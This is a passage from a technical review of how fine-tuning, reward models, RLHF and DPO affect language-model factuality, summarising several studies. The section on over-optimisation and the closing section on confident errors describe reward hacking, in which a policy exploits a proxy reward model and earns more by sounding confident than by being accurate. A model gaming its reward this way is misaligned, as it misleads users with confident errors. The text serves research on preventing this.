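| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

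After memorising only Unknown facts, the model got 44% of the HighlyKnown questions wrong, although the base model had answered them correctly with every prompt. The best training set contained partly known (MaybeKnown) facts. With early stopping, a model trained on these answered 69.9% of the MaybeKnown test questions correctly, compared with 60.1% for one trained on HighlyKnown facts. A rule that kept only the facts a model always answers correctly would therefore discard the most useful demonstrations.

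Early stopping is the easiest remedy, but real tuning sets mix many tasks, and each may have a different best stopping point. Deleting the Unknown examples or replacing their answers with "I don't know" avoids this problem. The study used a single model and one-line answers, which left open how much the effect matters for ordinary assistants.

### FLAME and the trouble with human-written answers

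In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues at Meta and two universities studied longer answers, starting with a pilot on biographies. Llama-2 7B, a base model, had a FActScore of 39.1% when it wrote from memory and 55.4% when it could draw on retrieved documents. Yet the model tuned on the more accurate biographies, written with retrieval, scored 35.7%, while one tuned on the biographies written from memory scored 37.9%.

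The same effect was stronger with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The score fell to 23.5% when the retrieval-backed biographies served as the better answers and the model's own as the worse ones. It rose to 41.6% when both answers came from the model itself and FActScore determined which was better.

The main experiment tuned Llama-2 70B on 3,200 prompts from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, with the best human-written answer to each. FLAME first uses a model to classify each prompt by whether it calls for a factual answer. A request for a brief history of coffee does, but one for a story about a pig going to the moon doesn't. For each factual prompt, FLAME then replaces the human answer with ten answers sampled from the base model, which gets five worked examples to show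 it the format. Other prompts keep their human answers.

The second stage uses DPO with two kinds of preference pairs. For the usual kind, the tuned model ranks answers by how well they follow the instruction. For factual prompts, a fact-checker with access to documents also computes the share of correct claims in each of four answers, and the answers with the highest and lowest shares form an extra pair. Lin and colleagues discarded this extra pair if its two answers differed too much in how well they followed the instruction.

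| Llama-2 70B on biographies | FActScore | Correct facts per answer | Wrong facts per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with worked examples | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Tuned on human answers | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| FLAME, first stage | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Tuned on human answers, then standard DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| FLAME, both stages | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Tuning on human answers lowered the score by 8.4 points, but it also made the biographies longer, with more correct facts and more wrong ones. Part of the drop may therefore come from length rather than from unfamiliar facts. The pilot separates these two causes better, because its two tuned models produced about the same number of correct facts, 13.4 and 13.5, while the number of wrong ones rose from 21.8 to 23.7.

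The full method produced 6.5 fewer wrong facts and 1.3 more correct ones per biography than standard tuning and DPO. The model got no worse at following instructions, as an automatic judge preferred its answers 51.2% of the time. The full method still scored below the base model.

A later attempt to reproduce FLAME's first stage failed. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen3-4B on 3,468 Open Assistant prompts. Evidence supported 36.0% of the claims they could check in the model's biographies after ordinary tuning, and 34.0% after FLAME's first stage. They point out that a base model's own answers contain mistakes, which training on those answers may reinforce. Llama-2 70B may have made fewer mistakes than Qwen3-4B, which is about a seventeenth of its size.

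### Three accounts of the cause

Researchers have since reproduced the damage in several open models, but they explain it differently. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trace it to attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight a model gives each earlier token when it computes the next one. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, degree subject and university. Through extra pretraining, they taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of these people, half for training and half for testing, and left the other 1,000 unknown.

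Replacing the training examples for one attribute with examples about people the model did not know cut test accuracy on that attribute by more than half (from 54.9% to 25.2% for birth years). Even a few unknown facts did serious harm if the training data contained no known facts of the same type. As the share of unknown facts rose, the model also gave less attention to the person's name when it began to state the fact. A penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers from changing reduced the loss of accuracy, which suggests that the shift in attention partly causes the loss.

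The errors spread to questions with similar wording, whether or not they had a similar meaning. For example, if the training task asks whether someone's birth year is odd, asking whether it is even changes the meaning but hardly any of the words. Accuracy dropped by 17% across tasks like this, but by only 7% when the question kept its meaning and used quite different words.

Dang and colleagues propose a remedy called KnownPatch, which puts some known facts at the end of training. They first trained a model only on unknown facts, then finished with known facts, which made up 20% of the total. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts, while training on the same examples in random order gave lower accuracy. The patch also helped with attributes that it left out, so the model had evidently kept those facts and only had trouble retrieving them. The researchers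 repeated key experiments on three other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, attribute hallucinations after fine-tuning to interference between similar names. They trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 8 billion parameters on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts in training, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

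To find the cause, they taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. With a million new facts, the realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points. The codes never cut it by more than 4 points, although the model learned those facts just as completely. In sets of 10,000 facts, the drop in accuracy was larger when the model's internal representations of the new names were closer to those of real cities, ranging from 2.1 points for codes to 10.3 for realistic names.

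Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which every new fact also changes the scores of stored ones:

change in score = learning rate × answer term × overlap between the two names

When a model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its score for "Greece" as the location of Milan also rises, in proportion to how similarly it represents the two places. With enough such facts, "Greece" overtakes "Italy". The model's representation of a random code overlaps little with that of Milan, so learning a fact about the code does little harm.

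Developers have two tested remedies. If the model doesn't need the new facts, they can update only its attention layers. In testing, a model tuned this way learned the question format and kept 93.1% accuracy on the other well-known facts, but learned only 1% of the new ones. If the model does need the new facts, developers can use self-distillation. They first train the model on known facts for one pass and save a copy, then continue training on the full set with a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the copy. In testing, accuracy on well-known facts fell by only 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary tuning.

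These results don't fit well with the attention account. When Kaplan and colleagues froze the attention layers and trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, the damage was as bad as with ordinary tuning. A change in the attention layers' own weights is therefore unlikely to be the root cause. Attention could still be involved, because frozen attention layers can attend differently if their inputs change.

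Kaplan and colleagues also argue against Schulman's account. They reason that if the damage came from a learned habit of answering regardless of knowledge, unknown facts about codes and about names should do equal harm. But a model could learn to supply countries for codes that look like nothing else in its training text without changing how it treats ordinary names. Their measure also covers only questions that the model used to get right, whereas Schulman was mainly concerned with guesses about facts it never learned.

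The best evidence for a learned habit comes from Becker and colleagues. They built three training sets with the same prompts, the same 302 refusals and the same number of ordinary answers, and varied only how many of the factual claims in those answers the base model had already learned. They then asked each tuned model for 500 biographies.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies declined | Share of checked claims supported |
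|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models had seen refusals equally often, but only the one whose other demonstrations stayed within its knowledge learned to decline many biographies. This is close to what Schulman's argument predicts, although he had expected that teaching a model when to decline would need reinforcement learning, and here demonstrations alone taught it something about that. The answers in the 0% set were somewhat shorter, so the comparison isn't perfect. Developers have to deal with both interference, which seems the better explanation for why tuned models lose facts they had, and a learned habit, which seems the better explanation for why they guess at facts they never had.

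### Learning from a stronger model

Many demonstrations come from other models, which are cheaper than human writers and often more accurate. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because those answers would include facts the small model had not learned. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's output. The models copied ChatGPT's style much better than its accuracy. Crowd workers rated their answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed little or no improvement on tasks that the training examples did not cover heavily.

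Training a small model on a stronger model's answers can make it worse at recalling facts from memory. Kaplan and colleagues tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of answers written by an OpenAI model. The share of its answers that an automatic judge preferred rose from 38.8% to 50.5%, but its accuracy on a held-out set of facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. With self-distillation, the judge preferred 52.3% of its answers and its accuracy was 85.2%, so the loss is avoidable. Becker and colleagues compared Open Assistant with the far larger Tülu 3 collection, which includes many answers from stronger models. Tülu 3 raised Qwen3-4B's score on a test of following instructions from 57.5% to 71.7%, but the share of claims in its biographies that were supported fell from 36.0% to 34.4%.

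Small models can now learn reasoning from a stronger model's examples. In 2025, DeepSeek tuned small Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1, most of them worked solutions, and the small models became far better at mathematics. Unlike a person's birthday, a method for solving equations applies to many problems, so a model can learn it from examples. A developer can therefore copy a stronger model's worked solutions fairly freely, but should check its factual answers against what the smaller model knows.

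### Keep, rewrite or drop

According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took care to match the demonstrations for Llama 3 to what the model had learned in pretraining. Becker and colleagues do this claim by claim with a method called Recall Rewrite:

1. A language model splits the demonstration into atomic claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions.
2. It writes five questions about each remaining claim, and the base model answers each question twice.
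3. The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.
4. The language model rewrites every demonstration, leaving out any unknown claims, so one without unknown claims should come back more or less unchanged. If the language model judges that too little is left to answer the prompt, it writes a refusal instead, though a developer could also drop the example.

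One Open Assistant prompt asks what dark matter is. The human answer defines it and correctly adds that it makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. But all ten answers from Qwen3-4B put the figure at 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The model's answers contradicted the claim on all five questions, so the rewritten demonstration leaves it out. The definition stays because at least eight of the ten answers supported each of its claims. Training on the rewritten demonstration avoids teaching the model to state a figure it hasn't learned, but the demonstration loses a true and useful detail.

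The method makes mistakes. Nine out of ten answers correctly gave 1596 as the year Warsaw became the capital of Poland–Lithuania, but three named the wrong city, so the method dropped the date. Seven of the 302 refusals replaced answers that contained no unknown claims. Ten samples are also few, since a base model that gives the right answer one time in ten will miss it in all ten independent samples 35% of the time.

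Partly known facts make good demonstrations, so it seems better to keep a claim when in doubt. When Becker and colleagues ignored contradicting answers, the tuned model's biographies contained 29% more supported claims, and the share of claims that were supported fell only from 43.9% to 43.2%. The share fell further, from 82.8% to 80.5%, on WildHalu, a test whose 500 subjects are more varied.

Processing all 3,468 demonstrations cost $44 in language model fees, or about $13,000 per million demonstrations of similar length. Running the base model costs extra. Developers also have to repeat the sampling for each new base model because each has learned different facts.

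The larger drawback is in what the tuned model will answer. The table gives results for 500 biographies from Qwen3-4B, and the unsupported claims are calculated from the other figures. Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's own answers, as FLAME does, but removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. UNIT_cut, an earlier method, starts from the human answers and removes claims that the base model considers improbable.

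| Demonstrations | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| UNIT_cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims and half of the supported ones, largely because the model tuned with it declined to write half the biographies. Most of those were about people for whom the ordinarily tuned model had made things up. Becker and colleagues count a refusal as fully supported when they compute FActScore, so the method's rise from 34.1% to 76.4% is weak evidence about the accuracy of the biographies the model did write.

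On WildHalu, the same model declined to answer about only 55 of the 500 subjects, and the loss of detail is easier to see. Supported claims per answer fell from about 16 to 14. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in the instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing, which left little room for factual error.

Recall Rewrite suits uses where a false statement does much more harm than no answer. For a general assistant, UNIT_cut looks like the better choice, since it removed a third of the unsupported claims in the biographies and almost none of the supported ones.

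## Training a reward model and optimising the language model against it

RLHF strengthens whatever the reward model scores highly, so the comparisons behind the reward model matter as much for factuality as the demonstrations do.

### Collecting comparisons

OpenAI's InstructGPT was a set of tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe using a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who wrote the demonstrations and compared answers.

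For each prompt, a labeler saw between four and nine answers. The labeler scored each one from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as invented content, and then ranked them from best to worst. Ranking K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The roughly 33,000 training prompts therefore produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less any ties, which OpenAI dropped. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labeled by only one person each.

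Few of these comparisons tested knowledge directly. About 46% of the prompts asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement, while 12% were open questions and 3% were questions about a supplied text. OpenAI also generally told labelers to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, so the comparisons probably covered few specialist facts.

The instructions asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but their order of priority changed during the project. While labelers were producing training data, including the data for the reward model, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, it told them that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more, except when one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law.

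Labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, close to the 73% agreement among researchers on an earlier OpenAI summarisation project.

### From rankings to a score

The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. For a prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one, its loss is

loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

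where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the gap between the scores into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the first answer 1.2 and the second 0.2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler will prefer the first answer. If the labeler did prefer it, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeler chose the second answer, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and the training step pushes the scores about 2.7 times as hard.

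Reward model training depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. They also processed all the pairs from one ranking together, because when they shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model trained on each answer several times and overfitted within a single pass.

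The final reward model had 6 billion parameters and was used for language models of all three sizes, because training a 175-billion-parameter one was unstable. In a test with five groups of labelers, reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Even a perfect predictor would fall well short of 100%, because labelers disagree with each other. If two labelers agree on 73% of pairs, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single labeler 73% of the time if all the disagreement came from toss-ups, and 84% of the time if it were spread evenly across pairs.

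### What the score leaves out

The gap between two answers' reward scores reflects how consistently labelers prefer one to the other, not how much better the preferred answer is. If 73 out of 100 labelers prefer one answer, the gap that minimises the average loss is about 1, whether the other answer contains a clumsy sentence or recommends a lethal drug dose.

Truth affects the score only if labelers notice it and give it enough weight. Suppose labelers compare two biographies of a minor painter, one brief and accurate, the other fuller but with the wrong birthday. One labeler in five checks the date and picks the accurate biography, while 70% of the others pick the fuller one. The accurate biography then wins only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44% of comparisons, and a reward model that fits these choices will score the inaccurate one about 0.24 higher. With these numbers, the accurate biography scores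 higher only if at least 29% of labelers check the date.

Even when the accurate biography wins, the comparison doesn't record why, so the reward model could just as well learn that shorter biographies are better. InstructGPT's labelers did tick a box for invented content, but the reward model's loss uses only the ranking. With enough varied comparisons, a reward model can learn to score true answers higher where it already encodes the relevant facts. For other facts, it can only learn features that tend to accompany true answers, and some of these, such as confident wording, accompany false ones too.

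### How well reward models pick the factual answer

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can recognise accurate answers, using 475 prompts from real users. For each prompt, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one accurate answer out of four, so random scoring would succeed 25% of the time. Some of the wrong answers are natural mistakes, and others come from models told to make subtle factual errors.

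| Model | Accurate answer picked |
|---|---|
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% |

These are the highest and lowest factuality scores among the 21 models with the best overall results, along with three others. Even the highest-scoring model preferred a false answer about one time in eight. The Skywork model, a conventional reward model with 8 billion parameters, did better than the general-purpose models Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which presumably know far more facts, so knowing more is evidently not enough to judge well. In Malik and colleagues' own reward models, training on one public collection was better for factuality and training on another was better for safety.

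The test is probably easier than judging answers during training, because Malik and colleagues kept an answer only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate, which removes many of the hardest cases. Those two models may also have missed the same errors. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well the best judges do now.

Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts useful results by having 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. A reward model's average benchmark score correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of its choices, and factuality was the most predictive of the benchmark's six parts. The correlation was weaker for PopQA, a test of short factual questions.

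The benchmark was much worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model against 17 reward models. Decent and good reward models produced about equally good policies, and some of the highest scorers barely helped. The failures came mostly from reward models built on a different model from the policy, or trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than using that reward model directly.

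### The reinforcement learning objective

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's policy to maximise

objective = average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

In the first average, x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, and r is the reward model's score. The policy assigns the answer probability π(y | x), and the starting model assigns it probability π₀(y | x). The second average is over passages z of ordinary pretraining text.

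The term with β is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. The logarithm in this term, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence from the starting model. It measures how far the policy has moved, in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. OpenAI set β to 0.02. If the policy has become 100 times as likely as the starting model to give a certain answer, the penalty is 0.02 × ln 100, or about 0.09, which is small compared with a score gap of 1. With β at 2, the penalty would be 9.2, and training would change the policy very little. Labelers rated models trained with β at 0 or 2 poorly, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

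Without the γ term, the policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and their scores differ by 1. With β at 0.5, the ideal policy gives the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, or at odds of e² to 1. With β at 0.02, the odds are e⁵⁰ to 1, so it gives that answer almost always. In practice, training ends long before the model reaches the ideal policy, so the length of training also limits how much the model changes.

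The KL penalty does not depend on whether an answer is true. It penalises a shift from an invented birthday to "I don't know" as much as an equally large shift the other way. It therefore protects factuality only to the extent that the starting model was factual.

The γ term rewards the policy for still predicting pretraining text well. OpenAI added it because reinforcement learning had lowered scores on standard tests, including SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a passage. Setting γ to 27.8 greatly reduced these declines. Raising β to as much as 100 times its usual value did not fix them.

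OpenAI trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round, the policy answered 512 prompts and the reward model scored the answers. A second network, the value function, predicted the expected score. PPO then raised the probability of tokens in answers that scored higher than expected and lowered it for tokens in answers that scored lower, while limiting how much each update could change the policy. The policy generated 256,000 answers over the full run, or about eight per prompt.

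### Best-of-n sampling and DPO

A developer can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. The model's parameters stay the same, but the answers that users see follow a different distribution, and its KL divergence from the original is at most

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. Each extra nat requires almost three times as many answers, so best-of-n can't move far from the original model with a reasonable amount of compute. It also has to generate all n answers for every question, whereas reinforcement learning does its extra computation once, during training. Both methods can only use answers that the model writes. If the model guesses a birthday at random, 64 guesses include the right date just 16% of the time.

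DPO, which needs no separate reward model, relies on the formula for the ideal policy above, which also works in reverse. Given any policy, one can compute the scores for which it would be ideal:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

Putting this into the reward model's loss cancels the constant, because both answers have the same prompt. The result is a loss that contains only the language model's own probabilities:

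loss = −log σ(β log(π(preferred) ÷ π₀(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) ÷ π₀(rejected)))

At the start of training, π and π₀ are equal, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the difference inside σ becomes 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63.

DPO is simpler than PPO and takes less compute because the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training, but it learns only from the pairs in its data. Since the loss depends on the probability of one answer relative to the other, training can lower the probability of both, as long as the rejected one drops more. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody has compared.

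DPO does not correct errors that labelers miss. If they preferred the biography with the wrong birthday, DPO trains the model directly towards it. DPO and PPO can produce models of similar overall quality. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a DPO model trained on the same comparisons reached 60.3. Their best PPO model scored higher, but most PPO runs with a suitable reward model only matched the DPO model.

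### Over-optimisation

If training continues long enough against a fixed reward model, the policy learns to produce answers that score well without being good. This is over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking. Suppose the starting model gives exact dates mainly when they are correct. Labelers will tend to prefer answers with exact dates, and the reward model will learn to score them highly. The policy can then raise its score by putting exact dates everywhere, so they no longer indicate that the answer is right.

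Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for a huge number of human labels. In place of human labellers, they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell.

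Two formulas fit the gold score well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model,

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the proxy reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. The table shows the best-of-n formula with invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL (nats) | Gold score |
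|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few answers, and beyond about 150 the extra answers do harm. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score declines more gradually, returning to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, compared with four times for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also requires much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

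Gao and colleagues conclude that random error in the proxy explains only part of this. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent noise with the same variance, half of any rise in the proxy score would be real. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall. One likely cause of the fall is that the policy moves to kinds of answers that the training comparisons didn't cover, where the proxy's errors are no longer random.

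Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, while repeating the same ones four times had no effect. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

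DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Less capable models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

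A newer study links the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies built on models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It found that

performance ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The formula leaves out constant factors, but it implies that data become a bottleneck quickly. Once log M is the smaller number, moving the policy further brings no gain. To make use of twice the KL divergence, a developer would need to square the number of comparisons, say from 1,000 to a million, and performance would rise by only about 41%. The formula fitted the results closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation.

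To detect over-optimisation, practitioners need a second measure that played no part in training, such as new human comparisons or a reward model trained on different labels, because the original reward model's score rises throughout. They usually save copies of the policy during training, plot both measures against KL divergence, and keep the copy saved before the second measure starts to fall. Sudden growth in answer length or a new stock phrase in every answer is an early warning.

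For factuality, the second measure has to check facts. Gao and colleagues' gold model was itself trained on people's preferences, so its score could peak well after the share of true claims had started to fall. Counting the supported and unsupported claims in each saved copy's answers to a fixed set of factual prompts would show this. Best-of-n sampling can test the reward model with little compute before reinforcement learning starts. If the share of true claims drops as n grows from 4 to 64, the reward model is already favouring errors.

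### InstructGPT's factual results

In 85% of comparisons, labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3. The effect on factuality was more complicated.

In the best-known comparison, Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT invented content in 21% of its answers on closed-domain tasks, such as summaries, where the answer should use only information in the prompt. The rate for GPT-3 was 41%. But this compares the finished model with one that had no tuning. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), also included the model tuned only on demonstrations. The announcement's figures combine all three model sizes.

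| | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented content | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| TruthfulQA score | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The model tuned only on demonstrations invented content 7.8% of the time, less than half as often as InstructGPT. InstructGPT's rate is 17.2% in the announcement and 21% in the paper, and neither document explains the difference. Instruction tuning could therefore have produced almost all of the improvement over GPT-3, and RLHF could then have reversed some of it. Labelers still preferred the RLHF models' answers overall.

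The two models differ in more than RLHF, so this comparison does not show that RLHF more than doubled the rate of invention. The demonstrations-only model went through its demonstrations 16 times. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from a separate model that had gone through them only twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. OpenAI did not publish an invention rate for that starting model.

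Length may also play a part, because a single invented detail counted against an answer and longer answers had more chances to include one. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens on labelers' own prompts and 88 on customers' prompts, so a model that copied them would probably write short answers too. Only 11.8% of the test prompts were closed-domain, so the sample was limited. The rates also depend on labelers spotting the inventions.

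RLHF looks better on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The test counts answers that are true and, because "I have no comment" is never false, also those that are both true and informative. The table gives Ouyang and colleagues' automatic scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. The last two columns show scores when the prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was completely certain.

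| | True | True and informative | True, cautious prompt | True and informative, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| Demonstrations only | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

The demonstrations-only model gave many more true answers than GPT-3, but nearly all of the extra ones were uninformative. Under the cautious prompt, about three-quarters of its true answers were uninformative. InstructGPT's true answers to the ordinary prompt were almost all informative. These results suggest that the demonstrations-only model invented so little on closed-domain tasks also because it tended to say less.

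These automatic scores overstate the RLHF models' gains, as two of TruthfulQA's creators, Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans, pointed out to OpenAI. Human graders found small but significant improvements over GPT-3, except in the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

The comparisons also affected how InstructGPT expressed uncertainty. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would almost certainly be destroyed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told labelers to reward humility. The reward model would then have learned to favour cautious wording even when the answer was clear.

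InstructGPT sometimes accepted false premises it should have rejected. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories from unnamed experts before adding that no hard scientific evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. The priority on helpfulness in the training labels may also have contributed, since an answer that accepts a question's premise can look more helpful than one that rejects it.

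### Model-written feedback and rubrics

Laboratories soon began to replace some human labelers with language models. Anthropic's Constitutional AI project in 2022 used about 135,000 comparisons from people and 183,000 from a model. By 2025, many reward models were language models that read the answers and wrote a judgement. Six of the 21 top models on RewardBench 2 worked this way, including the one with the highest factuality score.

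Model-written feedback costs less than human labeling, so it can cover far more prompts, and fatigue doesn't affect how a model judge checks details such as dates. A developer can also change the priorities by editing the judge's instructions, whereas OpenAI would have needed new labels to put truthfulness first in InstructGPT's training. However, a model judge's mistakes are systematic. If it has learned something false, it will apply that error to every answer it scores, while two human labelers may miss different errors.

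Some laboratories now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for answers to a particular prompt. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, on general tasks with a judge that had a separate rubric for each prompt. For the painter's biography, a rubric might add points for the correct birthday and deduct them for any other date. This solves one problem with comparisons, because the reward depends explicitly on the date. But a rubric covers only what its writer thought of, so an invented prize or marriage could go unpenalised. If a model wrote the rubric from memory, the birthday in it may also be wrong.

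Research on rubrics has started to catalogue such failures. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) sorted the errors that rubric-based judges made on RewardBench 2 by type, with a separate category for errors the rubric didn't cause. It also tested an alternative that gives the judge a more general evaluation skill, developed on a separate set of practice cases.

Training methods have changed as well. OpenAI's 2022 reward model overfitted when trained on the same comparisons more than once, but Malik and colleagues trained eight of their 18 best reward models on their data twice. None of these changes gives a reward model facts it lacks, so some developers now compute the reward from retrieved evidence instead.

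## How reward models come to favour confident errors

Reward models learn from the judgements of human raters. Researchers have found that raters miss more errors in confident text and that they mark down answers that admit doubt. Either tendency leads reward models to favour confident errors.

### When a confident guess pays

Suppose a model's confident answer to a question is right with probability p, and a rater who reads a wrong answer catches the error with probability d. If the rater approves of everything except the errors they catch, then

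expected approval = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) = 1 − (1 − p)d

The model could hedge instead, with something like "I'm not sure, but it may be 15 June". Suppose a hedged answer earns an average approval of 0.5. With p at 0.4, the model is wrong six times in ten, and a confident answer earns an average of 1 − 0.6d. The model therefore earns more by sounding sure unless raters catch more than five in six of its errors (d above about 0.83).

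These numbers are only illustrative, and the threshold changes a lot when they do. If a hedged answer scores h, a confident answer scores higher on average whenever d is below (1 − h) ÷ (1 − p). The table gives this threshold, which is the share of errors that raters must catch before hedging scores higher.

| Chance that the confident answer is right | Hedge earns 0.2 | Hedge earns 0.5 | Hedge earns 0.8 |
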